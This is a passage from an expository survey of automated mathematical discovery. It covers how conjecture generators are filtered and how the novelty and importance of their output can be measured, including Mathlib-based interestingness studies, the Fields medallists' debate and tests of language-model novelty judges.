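Five parallel runs left 8,281 conjectures. Pastorek removed 1,413 that graphs found in other runs refuted, and another 346 that were duplicates. None of the remaining 6,522 had a counterexample among about 348,000 graphs. Pastorek then examined the 100 that were exact for the most graphs:

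| Verdict | Conjectures |
|---|---|
| Rediscovery | 49 |
| Follows from a stronger conjecture on the list | 2 |
| Includes a condition that makes no difference | 1 |
| Not known to be trivial or false | 48 |

During the runs, the filter had flagged only 33 rediscoveries among all the survivors, so the audit presumably applied it differently or used a longer list. Some of the trivial survivors were true only because of how their terms are defined. One kind stated that any graph whose radius is below a certain size is connected, but only connected graphs have a radius.

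The top 100 probably contain more familiar results than the rest, because basic inequalities tend to hold with equality for many graphs and ranking by touch number moves them to the top. This is also a problem for TxGraffiti, which uses the same ranking to decide what mathematicians see first.

### Coincidences between concepts and between numbers

Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, worked in several areas of mathematics. As Davila describes it, HR built new concepts from old ones and looked for regularities shared by concepts it had generated independently, guided by explicit measures of interestingness. Looking for independence is sensible because a match between closely related definitions, such as the even numbers and the numbers divisible by two, is unsurprising. AM's observation that the numbers with three divisors are the squares of primes is more surprising because the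 two definitions have less in common. However, two long definitions that look different can still be the same definition worded differently, which was Eurisko's recognition problem.

The Ramanujan Machine, by Raayoni and colleagues, searches for formulas for constants such as π and *e*, particularly continued fractions. It keeps formulas whose values match the constant to high precision. Such a match is strong evidence that a formula is true. If a program tries a billion formulas and requires 50 matching digits, the chance of at least one accidental match is about 1 in 10⁴¹.

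Numerical agreement is no evidence of novelty, though, because a continued fraction can take endless forms. The golden ratio, about 1.618, has two expansions that look quite different:

1 + 1/(1 + 1/(1 + 1/(1 + …)))

1 + 2/(2 + 4/(2 + 4/(2 + …)))

Doubling the top and bottom of each fraction in turn converts one formula into the other, but a program that compared only the printed formulas would count two discoveries. Mathematicians have since proved whole families of the Ramanujan Machine's conjectures and generalised many of them. When one general theorem yields a dozen formulas, it seems fairer to count one discovery than twelve, so any claim about how many of the formulas are new depends first on how they are counted.

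### Does it matter if an automatic prover fails?

Language models add repetition to the flood. Chuharski, Rojas Collins and Meringolo (2024), in *Mining Math Conjectures from LLMs*, asked three models for conjectures about the solubilizer, a little-studied construction in group theory. The models also wrote code to search for counterexamples. They produced 757 outputs, of which 420 were unique:

| Result of the test | Unique conjectures |
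|---|---|
| The code found a counterexample | 109 |
| The code ran and found none | 40 |
| The code did not run | 271 |

A researcher who had previously written about the solubilizer checked all 420 conjectures and found only one in the literature, a theorem that had been in the prompt. Nearly all were new by that standard, but novelty was easy to achieve in such an unexplored area. ChatGPT, for example, went through a list of 20 numbers and made a separate conjecture for each, saying that the solubilizer could not have that many elements or could not have more. Removing exact duplicates does not filter out such conjectures. Chuharski and colleagues themselves describe the conjectures as "original, albeit simple".

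LeanConjecturer used a proof assistant to filter its output more strictly. Of its 12,289 statements, 4,130 were valid Lean and had no match in the library when it searched with exact?. It then ran aesop, a tactic that tries to prove statements automatically from a collection of standard rules, and aesop proved 354 of them. Onda and colleagues call the other 3,776 non-trivial, but this last check removed only 9% of the statements it tested. The system wrote 412 statements from one library file that contained a single theorem. Of these, 108 were valid and aesop could not prove them, but they are probably not all substantial variations of that theorem.

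A prover can fail for several reasons that have nothing to do with depth:

- The statement may be false. On 192 of LeanConjecturer's topology statements, a much stronger prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had 128 attempts at each and proved 47. Further training raised this to 50. Nobody knows how many of the others are true.
- The proof may need one easy fact that the prover does not try.
- The prover may not be familiar with the definitions. Pastorek expects this to be a problem for AutoGraphForge, because properties such as the zero forcing number were missing from the provers' training data.
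- The statement may have no mathematical content.

Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide an example of empty statements in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*. They were looking for problems of the stature of the Riemann hypothesis, and all 20 of their candidates passed the same three checks as LeanConjecturer's. But in the Lean versions they print, the only claim is that if an object belongs to a class with a certain label, and has a "proxy" and some "invariants" with other labels, then a labelled relation holds. No prover could derive that conclusion unless the definitions behind the labels connect them.

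One of the 20, "Multi Direction Candidate Screening Draft", is a list of possible research areas. Wong and colleagues write that it "is not a single conjecture" and give it 2 out of 10 for novelty, yet it passed in Lean as both new and non-trivial, so the checks did not distinguish this list from a conjecture. Wong and colleagues warn that the Lean checks are only probes, but they also interpret the perfect results as a sign that the candidates have "formal tension".

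Running the prover on the negation of each statement too would at least catch some of the false ones. The successful proofs are also informative. Onda and colleagues highlight a verified result that the closure of a pre-open set is semi-open. A set *A* is pre-open if it lies inside the interior of its closure, and semi-open if it lies inside the closure of its interior. The proof takes the closure of both sides of the first inclusion, and they concede that it is straightforward.

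An automated proof does not show that a conjecture is trivial either, because whether a result "follows at once" depends on the prover, and provers are now much stronger. *PatternMiner* (2026) describes a system that formulates conjectures and proves them. On five problems from a well-known survey by the combinatorialist Richard Stanley, it found and proved conjectures related to four, and it also proved an inequality that settles two conjectures by other mathematicians. A filter that discarded everything a 2026 model could prove would have discarded all of these results.

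### The Birch test and distance from famous conjectures

The mathematician Bryan Birch proposed a more demanding standard, which Yang-Hui He and Mikhail Burtsev set out in 2024. To pass the Birch test, a discovery must be automatic, with no human intervention. It must be interpretable, meaning that it is a concrete mathematical structure. It must also be non-trivial, which here means important enough to start new research, not just difficult to derive.

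Das (2026), in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, applies the test to HypothesiX, a system that combines GPT-5 with an extra reasoning layer and generated 78 conjectures about primes. (The paper also mentions 792 conjectures of which 420 were unique. Those figures describe Chuharski and colleagues' experiment, not HypothesiX, and the total should be 757.)

The main example concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Das asked for an inequality involving them that was "simple yet non-trivial". HypothesiX responded by defining a new function, *B*, which depends on a limit *x* and a number *Q*, where *Q* is a product of different primes including 2 and 3:

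1. Sort the primes up to *x* by their remainder on division by *Q*.
2. Find each remainder *r* for which neither *r* nor *r* + 2 shares a factor with *Q*.
3. For each of these, take the number of primes with remainder *r* or the number with remainder *r* + 2, whichever is smaller.
4. Add up the results to get *B*.

The conjecture is that the number of twin prime pairs up to *x* is at most *B* + 2 for any such *Q* and any *x* ≥ 7. Das tested it for *Q* = 30 and *Q* = 210, with *x* up to a million, and thought it likely to hold in general. The paper describes it as almost as difficult as the parity problem, a well-known obstacle in the study of primes.

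The conjecture is false. Let *Q* = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2310 and *x* = 13. The only prime up to 13 that does not divide *Q* is 13 itself. It can't contribute to *B*, because 11 and 15 both share a factor with *Q*, so *B* = 0. But there are three twin prime pairs up to 13: (3, 5), (5, 7) and (11, 13). Larger values of *Q* make the discrepancy worse. If *Q* is the product of all the primes below 100, then *B* = 0 at *x* = 100, but there are eight pairs up to 100.

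Das suggested that if the conjecture failed, it might be because 2 was too small to make up for the small primes when *Q* was large, and that is why it fails. Replacing 2 with a constant that depends on *Q* makes the inequality true, but then a simple counting argument proves it.

Das also proposes a way to score non-triviality automatically. Das rated 18 famous problems and conjectures about primes from 1 to 10 on six features, including how many consequences they have and how hard they are to prove. For a new conjecture, the system estimates the six ratings as a weighted average of the ratings of the 18, giving most weight to those it judges most similar, starting from the similarity of their wording. If θ is the resulting list of ratings, μ is the average for the 18, and Σ describes how the ratings vary together, the squared distance from the average is

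*d*² = (θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ).

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a conjecture's ratings are from the average, allowing for the fact that some ratings vary more than others and some rise and fall together. The new conjecture's score is the proportion of the 18 that are no further from the average than it is.

Distance from the average doesn't show whether a conjecture is above or below it. If the average difficulty were 7, a conjecture rated 4 would be as far away as one rated 10. This makes the scores of famous conjectures strange. Chowla's conjecture, which Das says mathematicians widely regard as harder and deeper than the Riemann hypothesis, scores 0, while the twin prime conjecture scores 0.06 and Legendre's conjecture 0.94. Das explains that a score near zero does not indicate triviality, and that a conjecture far from all the others is either important or malformed. If so, the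 score can't be used on its own to filter conjectures.

Another problem with the estimated ratings is that a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest rating in it. The lowest rating for difficulty of proof among the 18 is 5 out of 10, so the statement that there is a prime between 10 and 20 would get at least 5. The false conjecture about twin primes got 8.16, and another of HypothesiX's conjectures, which Das proves in the same paper, got 7.06. An embedding can show that a statement shares a subject with a hard problem, but easy and false statements can share that subject too.

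It is also doubtful that HypothesiX meets the condition about new research. Das used the function *B* to sketch a new method for studying twin primes and posed four open problems about it, but made clear that the machine did not generate these. So the conjecture led to further work, but by the person who had requested it and chosen it from a list of 78. The evidence would be better if other mathematicians used the function for their own purposes.

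## Can importance be measured before a result is used?

It can take decades to find out whether other mathematicians will use a result. A generator that produces thousands of statements a day has to choose among them much sooner, so researchers have looked for signs of importance that a program can compute immediately. They usually call the resulting score "interestingness".

### Rules that programs have used

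In 2000 Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh surveyed the measures of interestingness that discovery programs used. Colton's program HR combined several, with weights that a person set by hand. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, give formulas for five of them:

- Applicability is the proportion of known cases that are examples of the concept.
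- Comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps it took to construct the concept.
- Parsimony is 1 divided by the concept's number of inputs and outputs.
- Productivity is the proportion of concepts in the theory that the program built from this one.
- Novelty depends on how many other concepts have exactly the same examples. (The printed formula gives the proportion that do, so it rewards repetition unless one subtracts it from 1.)

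Suppose a program starts with multiplication and equality and has examined the whole numbers from 1 to 100. It can define the property "*n* equals itself" in one step and the primes in three. To define the primes, it works out which numbers divide which, counts each number's divisors, and requires the count to be two.

| Measure, when the concept is new | "*n* equals itself" | "*n* is prime" |
|---|---|---|
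| Applicability | 1 | 0.25 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 | 0.33 |
| Parsimony | 1 | 1 |
| Productivity | 0 | 0 |

The empty property does at least as well as the primes in every row, so no choice of positive weights for these four measures would put the primes first. Novelty would help the primes only if the program already had other properties that hold for every number. Productivity would favour the primes, but only after the program had built other concepts from them.

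Compression is a more principled criterion. Yoshua Bengio and Nikolay Malkin suggested in 2024 that valuable mathematics consists of short descriptions that lie close to many provable statements. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, uses a simple version, which is how much a library saves by stating a theorem once instead of repeating its proof wherever it is needed. If *u* later proofs use the theorem, *P* is the length of its own proof and *S* is the length of its statement, the saving is

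max(*u* − 1, 0) × *P* − *S*.

A technical lemma with a 30-symbol statement and a 200-symbol proof saves 9,770 symbols if 50 proofs use it. A theorem that only one later proof uses has a negative score, however deep it is. Fermat's Last Theorem would probably score badly, since mathematicians mostly wanted to prove it for its own sake. The saving is also unknown until the later proofs exist, so it can't be used to choose between new results.

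Patel and colleagues (2026) use the ratio of proof length to statement length, *P*/*S*, which is available as soon as someone has a proof. They reason that a short statement with a long proof is likely to be hard to see and worth recording. But routine work can also produce a high ratio. The statement that 1,000,003 is prime is very short, and the obvious proof divides the number by each of the 168 primes below 1,000. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines, so that result has a lower ratio even though it is more important.

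Tsoukalas and colleagues did not choose a rule themselves, but set up a search for one. In their system, a program develops concepts and conjectures from a small starting theory, and an interestingness measure, written as a short piece of Python code, guides what it develops next. A language model repeatedly rewrites the most successful measures. Formally, the search looks for the measure *I* that maximises the expected value of

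Σ γᵗ*R*ₜ,

where *R*ₜ is 1 if step *t* produces an item on a fixed list and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later steps less weight. For number theory, the list contained 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory book. The table gives the average number of these that the program reached in a one-minute run.

| How the program chose what to develop | Starting from zero, "add one" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic |
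|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Comprehensibility alone | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Best measures from two versions of the search | 9.6 and 10.2 | 22.4 and 24.0 |

HR's combined measures did worse than comprehensibility alone, which is a good argument against setting weights by hand. The search did much better than both when the program started with arithmetic, but only slightly better when it started with almost nothing.

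One of the evolved measures has the form

0.3 × structure + 0.2 × simplicity × (newness + type) + 0.15 × balance + 0.1/(1 + *c*) + 0.05 × ratio.

"Structure" counts an item's links and examples relative to how complicated its construction was, and "newness" is *e*^(−0.05 × the item's age). "Type" depends on whether the item is a concept, a conjecture or a theorem, and "simplicity" falls as the number of inputs rises. "Balance" and "ratio" compare examples with non-examples, and *c* counts component types. The only justification for the weights is that they worked.

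Tsoukalas and colleagues report that even the best measures rated equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant or vacuous statements. A bigger problem for discovery is that the search rewarded only rediscovery, so an important concept missing from the textbook would have received no reward.

### What mathematicians single out

Silvère Gangloff, a researcher at the University of Ostrava, points out that nobody had measured such rules against what mathematicians value. Gangloff used decisions that they had already made about 237,115 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and gave each theorem three yes-or-no labels:

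- A theorem is "marked" if its file's documentation gives it as a main result. There are 3,205 of these.
- It is "listed" if it appears on one of four curated lists, such as Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 famous theorems.
- It is "named" if its documentation calls it by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. There are 1,684 of these.

The three groups barely overlap. Gangloff then computed 15 features of each theorem that were available as soon as it was proved. They include the length of the statement, the number of hypotheses, the ratio of proof to statement, the number of areas the proof draws on, and the "dependency height", which is the length of the longest chain of earlier results that the theorem depends on. Each feature is a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so subfields with long proofs have no advantage.

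The score for a theorem *x* is a weighted sum of its features:

*I*(*x*) = *w*₁φ₁(*x*) + … + *w*₁₅φ₁₅(*x*).

Gangloff chose the weights by logistic regression, which assumes that the probability of a label is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*b* − *I*(*x*))) for some constant *b*, and tested them on files left out of the fitting. Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen theorem with the label above a randomly chosen theorem without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

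| What ranks the theorems | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of proof to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The full set of features clearly beat any single one, so the ratio and similar rules each capture only part of what mathematicians select. The judge was a general model, Qwen2.5-32B, which rated each result from 0 to 9 without being given its name. When it was also given the proofs, for a sample of about 24,000 theorems, it roughly tied with the features on marked and named theorems and beat them on listed ones, 0.820 to 0.775. Gangloff's explanation is that the judge has learned the canon, the results that people teach and survey. No feature of a theorem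 could supply this information, because it is about mathematicians.

An AUROC of 0.783 is less impressive to someone who has to read the output, because only one theorem in 74 is marked. If the same accuracy held across the whole library, the average marked theorem would rank below about 50,000 unmarked ones, though some unmarked theorems are presumably important ones that contributors overlooked.

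Gangloff also found that a single set of weights predicts all three labels well. For marked theorems, the shared weights have an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.783 for weights fitted to that label alone. Chance is 0.5, so the shared weights achieve 91% of the improvement over chance. For the other two labels, they achieve at least 98%. The shared weights give higher scores to a proof that is long for its statement, rests on a deep chain of results and draws on several areas. Giving each subfield its own weights made the predictions slightly worse, if anything.

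The weights partly transfer to libraries for two other proof assistants. In one, Metamath, they predict which theorems are on the list of 100 almost as well as weights fitted there, with an AUROC of 0.769 against 0.778. But their AUROC is 0.416, worse than chance, for results that have a name but are not named after a person. Most of those are elementary laws, such as the commutative law. These laws are among the most important results for the rest of mathematics, but a score that favours long proofs and deep chains is bound to rate them poorly.

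### How much of this is hindsight?

Gangloff concludes that, before anyone has used a result, one can predict whether mathematicians will single it out. In Mathlib, "used" can only mean used within the library, because most of its theorems were well known before they were added. Mathematicians had often spent decades using them, restating them and finding out which mattered.

A second test avoids much of this problem. Gangloff took 20,144 mathematics papers from 2010–2018 and tried to predict which results each paper stated in its introduction. Predictions from features of the statement scored only 0.529, barely above chance. Those from features of the proof scored 0.626, and the judge scored 0.669. Comparing results within the same paper is harder, but it is also closer to what a generator needs. Memorization does not explain the scores, since both methods did better on papers from after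 the models' release.

It was also difficult to predict which results later papers would cite by number. The features and the judge together scored 0.601. The authors' own choices of what to put in the introduction and what to call a theorem rather than a lemma were still a better predictor, at 0.625. Adding the features and the judge to those choices improved the prediction slightly.

Importance is harder to measure for conjectures than any of these tests suggest, because a conjecture has no proof. It therefore lacks a ratio of proof to statement and a dependency height, which were among the most informative features. Using only features of the statement lowers the AUROC for marked theorems in Mathlib from 0.783 to 0.674.

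### Theorems and definitions

Gangloff tested whether a theorem's later use indicates importance that its proof does not, by adding features such as the number of later proofs that use the theorem. The AUROCs changed by 0.000, +0.003 and −0.001. Later use alone gave AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.63, so it contains some information about what mathematicians select, but apparently none that the other features lack.

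The result was different for definitions. Mathlib's documentation lists 2,735 of 43,306 definitions as main ones, and the features available at the start predicted these with an AUROC of only 0.609. Later use reached 0.677, and the judge reached 0.549, barely better than chance. Weights fitted to theorems were almost useless for definitions.

The form of a definition also could not predict how much people would use it. Gangloff took the 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 and tried to predict which would be among the most used two years later. Once the calculation included each definition's use in 2024, the other features did not improve the prediction.

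A definition is valuable for the theorems it makes possible, and these do not exist yet when someone proposes it. This is a problem for programs like AM and Eurisko, which mainly proposed concepts. Gangloff suggests that a generator should keep a new definition provisionally, try to state and prove theorems with it, and judge it by the results. This method does not measure importance before the definition is used, but it lets the machine do some of the work of using it.

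### Choosing between close variants

Suppose a generator produces the true statement that α ≤ μ in regular graphs, where α is the independence number and μ is the matching number. It could also produce the special case for graphs where every vertex has three neighbours, the weaker bound α ≤ μ + 1, and many other versions. A useful measure of importance should identify the version worth keeping.

Gangloff built a test of this kind from theorems that mathematicians had singled out. A language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants of each theorem. Lean checked that these were well formed, and an automatic prover had to prove them. The resulting test had 1,467 groups, typically of six candidates, and the task was to find the original theorem in each group.

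With the trivial variants removed, the features ranked the original first in 62% of groups, compared with 45% for the judge and 26% for a random choice. Almost all of this success came from features that measured how predictable the statement was from the preceding text in its file. Contributors had written that text to lead up to the theorem they kept, so it revealed which statement was the original.

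Without these features, and with the trivial variants back in, the original came first in 33% of groups, against 21% by chance. Even this small advantage was probably an artefact, because the weights mostly reflected how the language model wrote variants. Gangloff refitted the weights without one type of variant, left out features that directly revealed how a variant had been built, and compared originals with variants of the missing type. The score ranked the original above weaker versions 55% of the time and above generalisations 56% of the time, against 50% by chance, but above special cases only 16% of the time.

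For a generator, this matters more than the high AUROCs, because a generator mostly has to choose between similar statements and rarely between a famous theorem and a routine lemma. LeanConjecturer, for example, generated hundreds of statements from a file containing one theorem. If a score rates such statements about equally, the top hundred conjectures from a large run could be a hundred versions of the same idea. Filters for trivial output would remove some of them, but they don't rank the rest.

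Gangloff suggests comparing variants by what each one helps to prove. An automatic prover could try this immediately by attempting the same set of other statements with each variant. The comparison would be slow and would depend on the statements chosen, but it would at least measure a difference between the variants.

### The pull of past taste

A score fitted to past choices can also be wrong about results in a new direction. The shared weights lower a result's score when a general language model assigns its statement a low probability, as it often will if the vocabulary is unfamiliar. They raise the score when the result depends on a long chain of earlier results, but the first theorems in a new subject have few earlier results to build on. Lenat, relying on his own taste, had misjudged AM's most original result, which concerned numbers with very many divisors.

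One weight works in the other direction, raising the score of results that are unlike earlier ones. Gangloff's data cannot show which effect is larger for a truly new subject, because every theorem in the sample belongs to mathematics that people already recognised. Gangloff also tested whether the features could predict later additions to the curated lists, using the lists as they stood at several dates. The AUROCs were between 0.80 and 0.85, but most of the additions were classical results that Mathlib's contributors had only recently formalised, such as Roth's theorem. Gangloff accepts that this forecasts what curators do more than where research will go.

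### Extending a line of theorems

Another approach uses the history of a subject to generate better conjectures. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) observe that new theorems often relax the hypotheses of old ones, strengthen their conclusions or move them to a new setting. Their Theorem Evolution Graph records these changes. Each node is a theorem, divided into its setting, hypotheses, conclusion and source. An arrow from one theorem to another describes what changed and what new idea the change required.

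An AI agent builds the graph from a seed paper. It follows citations backward and forward, adds the theorems it finds, and looks for a pattern that suggests a next step. It then searches the literature for the resulting conjecture, discards it if someone has already proved or posed it, and finally submits one conjecture.

One seed paper was about relabelling finitely many positions in Wythoff Nim, a game in which players remove counters from two piles. An agent that was not told to build a graph proposed a conjecture about relabelling a rectangle of positions. The agent with the graph found a related theorem from 2009 and proposed a statement that covered any finite relabelling in a family of such games.

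Kambhamettu and colleagues ran both kinds of agent on 30 seed papers, with the same model and budget. Three language models then chose between the two conjectures for each paper. Each model compared the pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times. Of the 90 comparisons, the graph agent won 50, the other agent won 29, and 11 were ties. Excluding ties, the graph agent won 63% (*p* = 0.02).

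That calculation treats three opinions about the same pair of conjectures as independent evidence. When Kambhamettu and colleagues used the 30 papers as the units instead, the graph's share was still 63%, but the *p*-value was 0.13. This test is more appropriate, and it leaves a fair chance that the graph made no difference.

A mathematician who had written 12 of the seed papers also compared the conjectures for those papers, without knowing which agent had produced which. They chose the graph's conjecture eight times and the other conjecture four times. This is encouraging, since few people could be better qualified to judge what should follow from a paper than its author. But with only 12 papers, random choices would produce a split of 8–4 or wider, in either direction, about 39% of the time.

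The judges' more detailed answers suggest a reason for the preference. They chose the graph's conjectures for significance by 103 to 54 and for ambition by 90 to 50, but chose the other conjectures for plausibility by 84 to 39. A broader statement is more significant if it is true, but it also has more ways to be false. A generator could therefore win comparisons of importance by producing broader statements, and nobody will know whether this explains the preference for the graph's conjectures until people have tried to prove many of them.

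### Asking an expert beforehand

FrontierMath Erdős uses a simpler method. Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, to choose his favourite unsolved problems that he considered both mathematically significant and difficult. He chose 68, about a tenth of the open problems. By his rough estimate, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026.

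The choice is one person's opinion, and Epoch AI calls it "highly subjective". When Bloom helped select problems for an earlier benchmark, he expected every mathematician to object to some of them. He thought the list would be good enough if they also recognised others as deep and important. The main advantage is that he made his selection before any of the problems were solved, so no AI system's success could influence his view of what mattered.

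His selection was probably a better guide to the problems' importance than to their difficulty for a machine. Across the benchmark run and further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra disproved Problem 74 all six times it tried, once for only $47. It solved four others at least once and none of the remaining 63. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, including failed attempts.

Bloom also rated the questions rather than their answers, and an important question can have a disappointing answer, such as a counterexample that exploits a detail of the wording. Epoch AI says that mathematicians still have to digest the five solutions. The method also depends on problems that experts already know. To rate a machine's own conjectures this way, somebody would have to read each one, but a score is wanted because there are too many to read.

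### Is solving famous problems the right goal?

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to using famous problems as a measure at all. Tao published their declaration and the list of signatories in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The declaration calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* reports that it came a week after AI had overcome one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls this a milestone in the history of mathematics.

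The medallists argue that when people solved a famous problem, the solution used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. AI companies can now produce the solution without the rest of this process. According to the declaration, they often rush to announce it before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. If this is right, a solved problem is weaker evidence of understanding than it used to be, even though the problem and the proof may be just as good.

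This is a strong argument against counting solved problems, but it does not show that AI solutions lack ideas. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture led to further results within weeks, after mathematicians studied and improved it. The declaration does imply that part of a result's importance depends on what people do after the proof, which no score computed at the time of proof can include.

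More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but some people objected. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not fully absorbed. He adds that it would be a discovery if celebrated problems turned out to be easy for machines.

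M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, also agrees about understanding but thinks the medallists are too uncritical of their own profession. He argues that universities and journals have rewarded producing papers for decades, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at it. His complaint also applies to measures of importance based on citations or on what authors write in their introductions, because these reflect what mathematicians chose to promote under a system that rewards output.

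In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees that people learn a great deal from working on a problem, whether or not they solve it. As a boy he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but discovered how repeated differences of powers behave, and he later understood that topic much better as a result. But he rejects the suggestion that understanding is the right goal for everyone. He thinks some mathematicians want understanding mainly to solve problems, others solve problems mainly to understand, and mathematics has benefited from having both.

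If Gowers is right, there may be no single scale of importance to measure. Gangloff's data partly support him. Individual authors had their own stable preferences about which of their results to put first, though these differences were small compared with the preferences they shared. But none of the 15 features measures how much a proof explains, so mathematicians could disagree about the value of understanding without this appearing in the data.

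## Can language models judge novelty?

For a study by Sternlicht and colleagues, a computer science professor spent about five hours comparing 30 pairs of machine-learning ideas, or ten minutes a pair. At that rate, comparing every pair in a batch of 100 ideas would take 825 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 308 ideas three times each for less than $15. So people who build idea generators usually have a language model judge the ideas instead. They use its judgments to report how novel their systems' ideas are, and often also to choose which ideas the system develops.

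### Rating ideas alone or in pairs

A pointwise judge rates one idea at a time, for example as novel or not novel, while a pairwise judge chooses the more novel of two. Judging 100 ideas pointwise takes 100 ratings, whereas comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, although a tournament can use far fewer. A pointwise judge needs a consistent standard for how new an idea must be to count as novel. Pairwise judging doesn't require that standard, but choosing the more novel idea doesn't show whether either one is novel.

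Models also tend to favour an idea because of its position in the prompt. The usual remedy is to ask again with the order swapped. A judge that always picks whichever idea comes first will then vote once for each, which produces a tie instead of a false winner. Sternlicht and colleagues asked three times in each order, counted the six votes and recorded an even split as a tie.

Pooling votes should reduce random errors too. If a pointwise judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three ratings is right with probability

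0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.78.

Using three ratings instead of one improved the pointwise judges in this study by at most 4.7 points and made some slightly worse. Apparently, a judge that is wrong about an idea tends to repeat the mistake.

### A test built from peer reviews

In October 2026, Sternlicht and colleagues tested six judges on submissions to ICLR 2026, a conference that publishes its reviews. A model extracted the passages where reviewers affirmed or disputed a paper's originality, and an annotator agreed with it on 47 of the 50 they checked. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with ratings in the top tenth of its area. Papers in the less novel group met the opposite conditions. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. The judges saw only the abstracts, without any results.

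The second version of the test kept the 154 novel papers but replaced the others with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only the name of a research area. Each pair matched a novel paper with a less novel idea from the same area.

The table gives each judge's score with the standard prompt. The pointwise score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. For each label, F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the proportion of the judge's uses of the label that are correct and *R* is the proportion of ideas with that label that the judge labels correctly. The pairwise score is the percentage of correct choices, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would score about 50 in every column.

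| Judge | Pointwise, human ideas only | Pointwise, human and generated | Pairwise, human ideas only | Pairwise, human and generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | 69.1 | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 82.8 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 87.0 | 66.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 85.4 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 70.5 | 85.4 | 80.5 |

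Opus 4.6 scores at least 80 in every column, which is far better than chance. But the conference accepted one group of human papers with its highest ratings and rejected the other with its lowest, so the groups differ in quality as well as novelty. A judge could therefore score well by recognising good papers without assessing their novelty.

In the pairwise test, five of the six judges did worse when the less novel ideas came from a machine. People use such judges to assess machine-generated ideas, so a judge's performance on human papers can be misleading.

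### The effect of mentioning reviewers

The standard prompt included a definition of novelty and a warning not to credit haphazard combinations of known methods. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed the warning, every judge's pairwise score on the version with generated ideas fell by 5 to 13 points, while scores on human pairs changed little. Without the warning, judges seem to give too much credit to generated ideas that haphazardly combine known methods.

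They also tried three much shorter prompts. In the first, they told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which one was novel. In the second, they asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. In the third, they told the judge that reviewers had found one idea *more* novel than the other. The table shows the pairwise scores with generated ideas.

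| Judge | Standard prompt | Reviewers found one novel | No reviewers | Reviewers found one more novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1 | 95.5 | 77.0 | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6 | 82.5 | 60.1 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 94.8 | 45.8 | 62.7 |

GPT-5.4's performance fell from nearly perfect to worse than chance when the sentence about reviewers was removed. The drop is 49 points as calculated here, but the study reports 52.6 because it counts ties as failures.

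The first short prompt seems more likely to have changed the task than to have made the judges defer to reviewers, because the prompt in the last column also mentions reviewers and does much worse. No reviewer had seen the generated ideas, so a judge could find the right answer by picking the abstract that looked more like a successful conference paper. On pairs of human papers, where both abstracts came from real submissions, scores with the first short prompt were within 1.3 points of those with the standard prompt. If it had made the models better at judging novelty, it should have raised those scores too.

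The effect persisted when the team rewrote all the ideas as short research plans in a common format, so writing style alone doesn't explain it. Counting ties as failures, GPT-5.4's score on these plans still fell from 90.3 to 22.1 without the sentence. But the plans keep the ideas' content, and a vague or generic plan may still look machine-made.

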